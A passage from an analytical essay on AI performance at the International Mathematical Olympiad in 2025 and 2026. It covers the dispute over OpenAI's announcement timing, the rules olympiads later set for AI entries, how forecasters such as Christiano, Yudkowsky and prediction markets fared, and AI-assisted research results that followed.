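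That is a good answer to the charge of breaking an agreement, but OpenAI owed the students courtesy even without one. It knew that they were teenagers at the end of a contest many of them had spent years preparing for. A week's delay would have done no scientific harm, since the proofs and their marks would have stayed the same. OpenAI risked losing only the chance to be first. The case for waiting was stronger than the case for posting that evening, although the IMO could have made things much easier by publishing one date for everyone.

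### Whether the students lost attention

The Australian volunteer argued that media coverage of the contest concentrated on AI and would otherwise probably have gone to the students. The volunteer added that OpenAI's post set off a rush among its competitors, so the students lost attention over the following days as well as on the first evening. Google moved its announcement from 28 to 21 July, which fits this description, although it had permission to do so.

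Brown said that OpenAI had respected the students by waiting for the ceremony to end. The students also may not have lost much coverage, because a yearly mathematics contest for schools rarely gets worldwide headlines, and some of the journalists who wrote about AI would not otherwise have written about the IMO. A few of their articles put the students first, such as NDTV's, whose 2025 headline was about humans outshining the AI models.

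In its own statement on the morning of the closing day, the IMO welcomed the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million competition for open-source models, which was to present its progress later that morning. The IMO also mentioned a fringe event where AI companies had shown their work to students, and said it expected their test results to be "of great interest" to the public. So the organisers wanted some attention for AI, but on a schedule they controlled.

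The volunteer's claim about the subject of the coverage is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether the press wrote less about the students in 2025 than in earlier years. The disruption to the students' celebration is easier to establish, because graders there were dealing with requests to mark AI proofs.

### Rules for AI entries after 2025

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) reacted within days. Its president had arranged for AI companies to enter the 2025 contest as part of sponsorship talks, without involving the committee, which had no signed agreements with them. On 28 July, the committee considered written terms and raised no concerns. Companies needed the IOI's approval before publishing results, had to wait until one week after the start of the closing ceremony, and could not mention each other. Those competing online, as OpenAI did, had to state that nobody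 had supervised their entry. The committee also asked every company to disclose all human interaction with its system.

These terms deal with most of what went wrong at the IMO. A company could no longer say it had not known the date, and readers would know whether an independent person had watched the system work.

For its own 2026 contest in Shanghai, the IMO does not appear to have published equivalent rules. The IMO's general regulations define participation in terms of teams from invited countries. What outsiders know about the AI entries comes mainly from two Chinese companies whose systems got full marks, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). In NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, a story from the news agency AFP, the conditions were these:

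- Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam.
- They had to submit their solutions within a set time.
- Human intervention during the test was forbidden, according to Xiaohongshu.
- The IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

This was clearer than the arrangement in 2025, at least for the companies that entered. Huawei took part at the IMO's special invitation, according to *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a promotional text on the Chinese news portal 中华网. The text quotes Dolinar's congratulations, which again cover the solutions and their score but not how Huawei's system produced them.

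The conditions still differed from the students'. According to *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Xiaohongshu's model used the programming language Python in its analysis. The students had no such help, and neither did the OpenAI and Google models in 2025. None of these accounts gives a limit on computing power.

The companies also did not wait a week to announce their results. The contest ended on Monday 20 July, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026). Huawei's result was public by the next evening and Xiaohongshu's by Wednesday. Dolinar's congratulations in Huawei's text suggest that the IMO had no objection. Any embargo the IMO set in 2026 was far shorter than the nine days it had asked for a year earlier.

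The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate school contest, set stricter terms for its 2026 AI track. Its rules rank AI systems separately from students and give awards only to publicly accessible models with downloadable weights, whose results the jury can reproduce independently (IOAI, 2026). Neither of the unreleased models that scored 35 at the 2025 IMO could have received an award under those rules.

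## What forecasters had expected and what the result told them

Forecasters had been estimating the probability of an AI gold medal since 2021, and most of their estimates were low. The forecasts are easy to check, but it is harder to say what people should have concluded about AI in general from the July 2025 scores, because some forecasts came true in ways the forecasters had not anticipated.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

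The best-known forecast came from an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2021 they looked for a concrete event they disagreed about and found one in the IMO. Christiano wrote up the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the students' time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

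They were betting credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. Each forecaster's score depends on the probability he gave to whatever actually happened, and the winner's lead is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\text{gold: } \log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit} \qquad\qquad \text{no gold: } \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

So someone who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold (a gain of one bit), but Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none came (about an eighth of a bit). Christiano at first presented this as a sensible way to update. He moved it to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable after a gold.

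Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the outcome in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to solve enough problems completely to win gold without partial credit. It could write many candidate proofs and choose among them by an automatic rule, but a company could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won gold. Christiano expected companies to grade themselves and would accept their verdict if it looked defensible. He would also give them the benefit of the doubt on whether they had adjusted the system after seeing the problems, if they made the attempt within a week of the exam. These terms were lenient enough for OpenAI's result to count despite the dispute over its graders. Google's officially marked score met the grading condition more easily, and Christiano conceded.

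Christiano had also written down how a gold would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump to far more capable AI, would rise from 30% to 50%. The first change takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a factor of two. By Bayes' rule, this means he thought a gold by 2025 was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Since his overall probability of a gold by 2025 was 8%, the two probabilities are 12.8% and 6.4%.

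Christiano planned to update his views less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. He thought medals were a noisy measure for machines because the first problem of each day is often nearly mechanical, others can sometimes be solved by brute force, and AI developers had four annual Olympiads in which a favourable set of problems might come up. He was more confident that machines would fail on the hardest problems, especially unusual ones in combinatorics, and gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads.

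Christiano's rule for picking that problem was to use Problem 6, but to use Problem 3 instead if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. For 2025, the rule selects Problem 6, which neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved. For 2024, it selects Problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve, although it did solve Problem 6, an algebra problem. Christiano was therefore wrong about the medal, but the event he had considered least likely, at 4%, did not happen.

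### The 2022 tournament and the prediction markets

Christiano's 8% was an ordinary expert opinion for its time. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts in fields such as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

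| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-level IMO score by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems with short answers) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored the same way as the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the experts beat the superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the IMO question, almost twice Yudkowsky's lead over Christiano. But across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and people's views on long-term risks, which is a good reason not to treat a better forecast on the IMO question as proof of insight into the distant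 future.

Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's IMO work, had been too pessimistic as well. In 2021 his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. He recalled this in his announcement thread and added, "Instead, we have IMO gold." Progress on MATH had overtaken another set of forecasts within a year, according to an article that a trader linked on the Manifold page, so the gold had little to do with refuting Wei's forecast.

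Manifold, a site where people trade in play money, opened its market in 2022 to track the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet. One trader soon pushed the price from 58% to 40%. The price was 45% before the 2025 contest and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The market resolved to "yes" when Christiano conceded.

Other markets on what sounds like the same event resolved to "no" or traded close to it. The Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to "no" on 29 July because the public could not use either of the models that had scored 35. A third market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, drew 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. It could resolve to "yes" only if one of two prize projects, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad, showed that an AI had won. Late trades priced "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

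The forecasting site Metaculus also opened a question about open systems, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, in March 2021. In October 2024, the median answer was July 2026, with a middle range from March 2025 to October 2028. By 4 July 2025, two weeks before OpenAI's post, the median had moved slightly, to 21 June 2026, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). The same list gave 10 January 2026 for a publicly available language model. The median was very accurate for an open system, because one reached gold level under official grading in July 2026. Commentators who read such dates as forecasts for any AI would conclude instead that Metaculus was a year late.

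### Whether the exam could reveal a new ability

Greg Burnham, who wrote both of Epoch AI's pieces on the contest, had argued in the preview that a medal was a poor measure because the gold threshold depends on what students find hard, and AI systems find different things hard. He thought a gold from a language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs, but he was more interested in whether a model would solve a problem creatively, since that might carry over to other fields.

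Burnham gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems, and two models solved more. The preview gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result for it, but Google entered Gemini instead. Burnham gave only a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6. Both models solved Problem 3. Burnham had chosen Problems 3 and 6 because they are normally the hardest, but in 2025 Problem 3 was only of medium difficulty.

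Burnham later argued from the problems' difficulty ratings and the models' proofs that the models had shown no new ability. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think could solve a problem rated harder than any of the five the models solved, and the public Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved Problem 3 in MathArena's test. All five could be solved with fairly obvious approaches. Problem 1, the easiest for people, was the most revealing, because both models needed paragraphs of algebra to reduce the triangle of points to a smaller one, which a student can see how to do at once. Problem 6 required nearly every skill an IMO problem can involve, so the models' failure to solve it ruled out only extremely fast progress.

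The models' reliability did impress Burnham. Each model submitted one proof per problem and got all five right on a hard-to-verify task. If its chances on each problem were independent, a system with an 80% chance per problem would get all five right only about a third of the time, and one with a 95% chance would do so about three times in four. Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged 13.3 of the 35 points available on these problems.

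Burnham was right that the exam could not distinguish a model that had just passed medium difficulty from one close to solving the hardest problems. His argument is weaker if it implies that reliability is a lesser kind of progress. A long argument fails if any step fails, so a model that makes fewer mistakes can attempt longer work even without a new kind of idea. A single exam, with an undisclosed number of attempts behind each proof, couldn't show how reliable either model was.

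### From contest problems to research

Wei saw the result as the latest step in a progression toward problems that take longer to solve. He estimated that a typical problem takes a top human about 0.1 minutes on GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute on MATH, 10 minutes on the AIME and 100 minutes on the IMO. The IMO figure is about right, since students have an average of 90 minutes per problem.

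Wei's list had no dates, so it showed the direction of progress but not how fast it was. The list still makes the distance to research easy to estimate. A mathematician's working year of 2,000 hours is 120,000 minutes, so a one-year project is about three tenfold steps beyond the IMO.

The mathematician Daniel Litt used the same comparison as a reason for caution. In a statement of 21 July 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, he called a gold "obviously immensely impressive" but said an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon". He noted that students spend an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed possible obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a shortage of training data, but added that some of them might be solved soon or might already have been.

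Kevin Buzzard also doubted that success on IMO problems would lead to progress in research. Marcus and Davis agreed, and pointed out that many top mathematicians did badly at such contests or never entered them, while many top scorers became competent but unexceptional mathematicians. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis called this "pure fantasy". By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996.

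Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI's team expected AI to prove new theorems within a year. That was a much weaker prediction than Schmidt's, since mathematicians prove new theorems every day and most are minor.

### The 2026 Olympiad

The first check came a year later at the IMO in Shanghai, where Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems scored 42 out of 42 under official grading. According to Richard Chen, Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of the three in its family. One forecaster's low-end prediction for AI mathematics in 2026 had been that AI would solve the hardest 2026 problem, and in *Hurtling through 2026* the forecaster marked it "decisively achieved".

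These scores came too late to affect Christiano's 4% forecast, which ran only through the end of 2025. But they showed that AI systems could now solve a whole paper, which removed the main reason for a smaller update. They also fit Wei's expectation of fast progress better than the idea that language models were stuck at medium-difficulty problems. Burnham had claimed only that the 2025 paper couldn't settle whether they were stuck.

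An entry from the chipmaker Nvidia shows more of how such a system works, because its developers published the model, the training data and the code. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra language model, with no tools or internet access. For each problem, the system first wrote 384 proofs. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. If none passed, it revised the best candidates using the criticisms and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

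The system scored 30, one point above that year's gold threshold of 29. It solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 completely and earned one point on each of the other two. The same score would have been five points short of gold in 2025, a simple example of Burnham's complaint about medals.

The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes and the two one-point attempts within 100. The remaining hours of computing brought no more points. The system overestimated its score at about 32. A separate panel of AI models made the same mistake, giving too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. Even with 16 verdicts per proof, these models could be wrong about the hardest problems, and using more models did not help. When Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue past the deadline, it found a better attempt at Problem 6 after nearly eight and a half hours,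 and independent mathematicians gave that attempt four points out of seven.

### New theorems and the Riemann hypothesis

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, dates the first research results to January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most people considered these problems easy, and one turned out to be an old problem from a Chinese olympiad selection test. In February, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. This was enough to make Hsu's prediction correct months before its deadline. These early results were real but minor, which was also roughly what Buzzard and Litt would have expected.

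That changed in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that this number grows barely faster than $n$, at most $n^{1+o(1)}$. The model used algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more such pairs. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and Liu reports that many consider it worthy of a top journal because the method was new. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case, which matters most to experts, remains open.

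Within a year of the 2025 IMO, a model found a new method for a well-known problem, which is something world-class mathematicians do. "World-class mathematicians" is too vague to score exactly, but "pure fantasy" was a bad forecast. Marcus and Davis were more accurate when they wrote that the tie for 27th place would "not immediately" change mathematics, because nearly ten months passed before the first major result.

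On 20 November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's statement, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, released with a short note. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers had certified it by the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that on the day of the release, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution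 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Litt's example, the Riemann hypothesis, was later proved with AI assistance, but his statement was reasonable given what people could foresee in July 2025. The IMO models had solved five problems of easy to medium difficulty, each designed to have a solution that a student could find in an afternoon. Nothing in those proofs suggested that AI would soon help prove the Riemann hypothesis. The eventual proof was also not quite the autonomous research Litt had been discussing. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

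The 2025 result was better evidence for the more modest claim that language models could learn to write long proofs in prose without a program to check them. Some later research grew directly out of it. Aletheia, which was built on Gemini Deep Think, generated, checked and revised proofs in ordinary mathematical language. OpenAI listed its IMO result among the steps toward the model it tested on ten research problems in February 2026, which solved about five. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much less closely linked to the 2025 result, because it came from a different company's model and was written in Lean.

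Burnham had singled out reliability as the real advance of 2025, but it was still a limit in research. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu notes that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen more.
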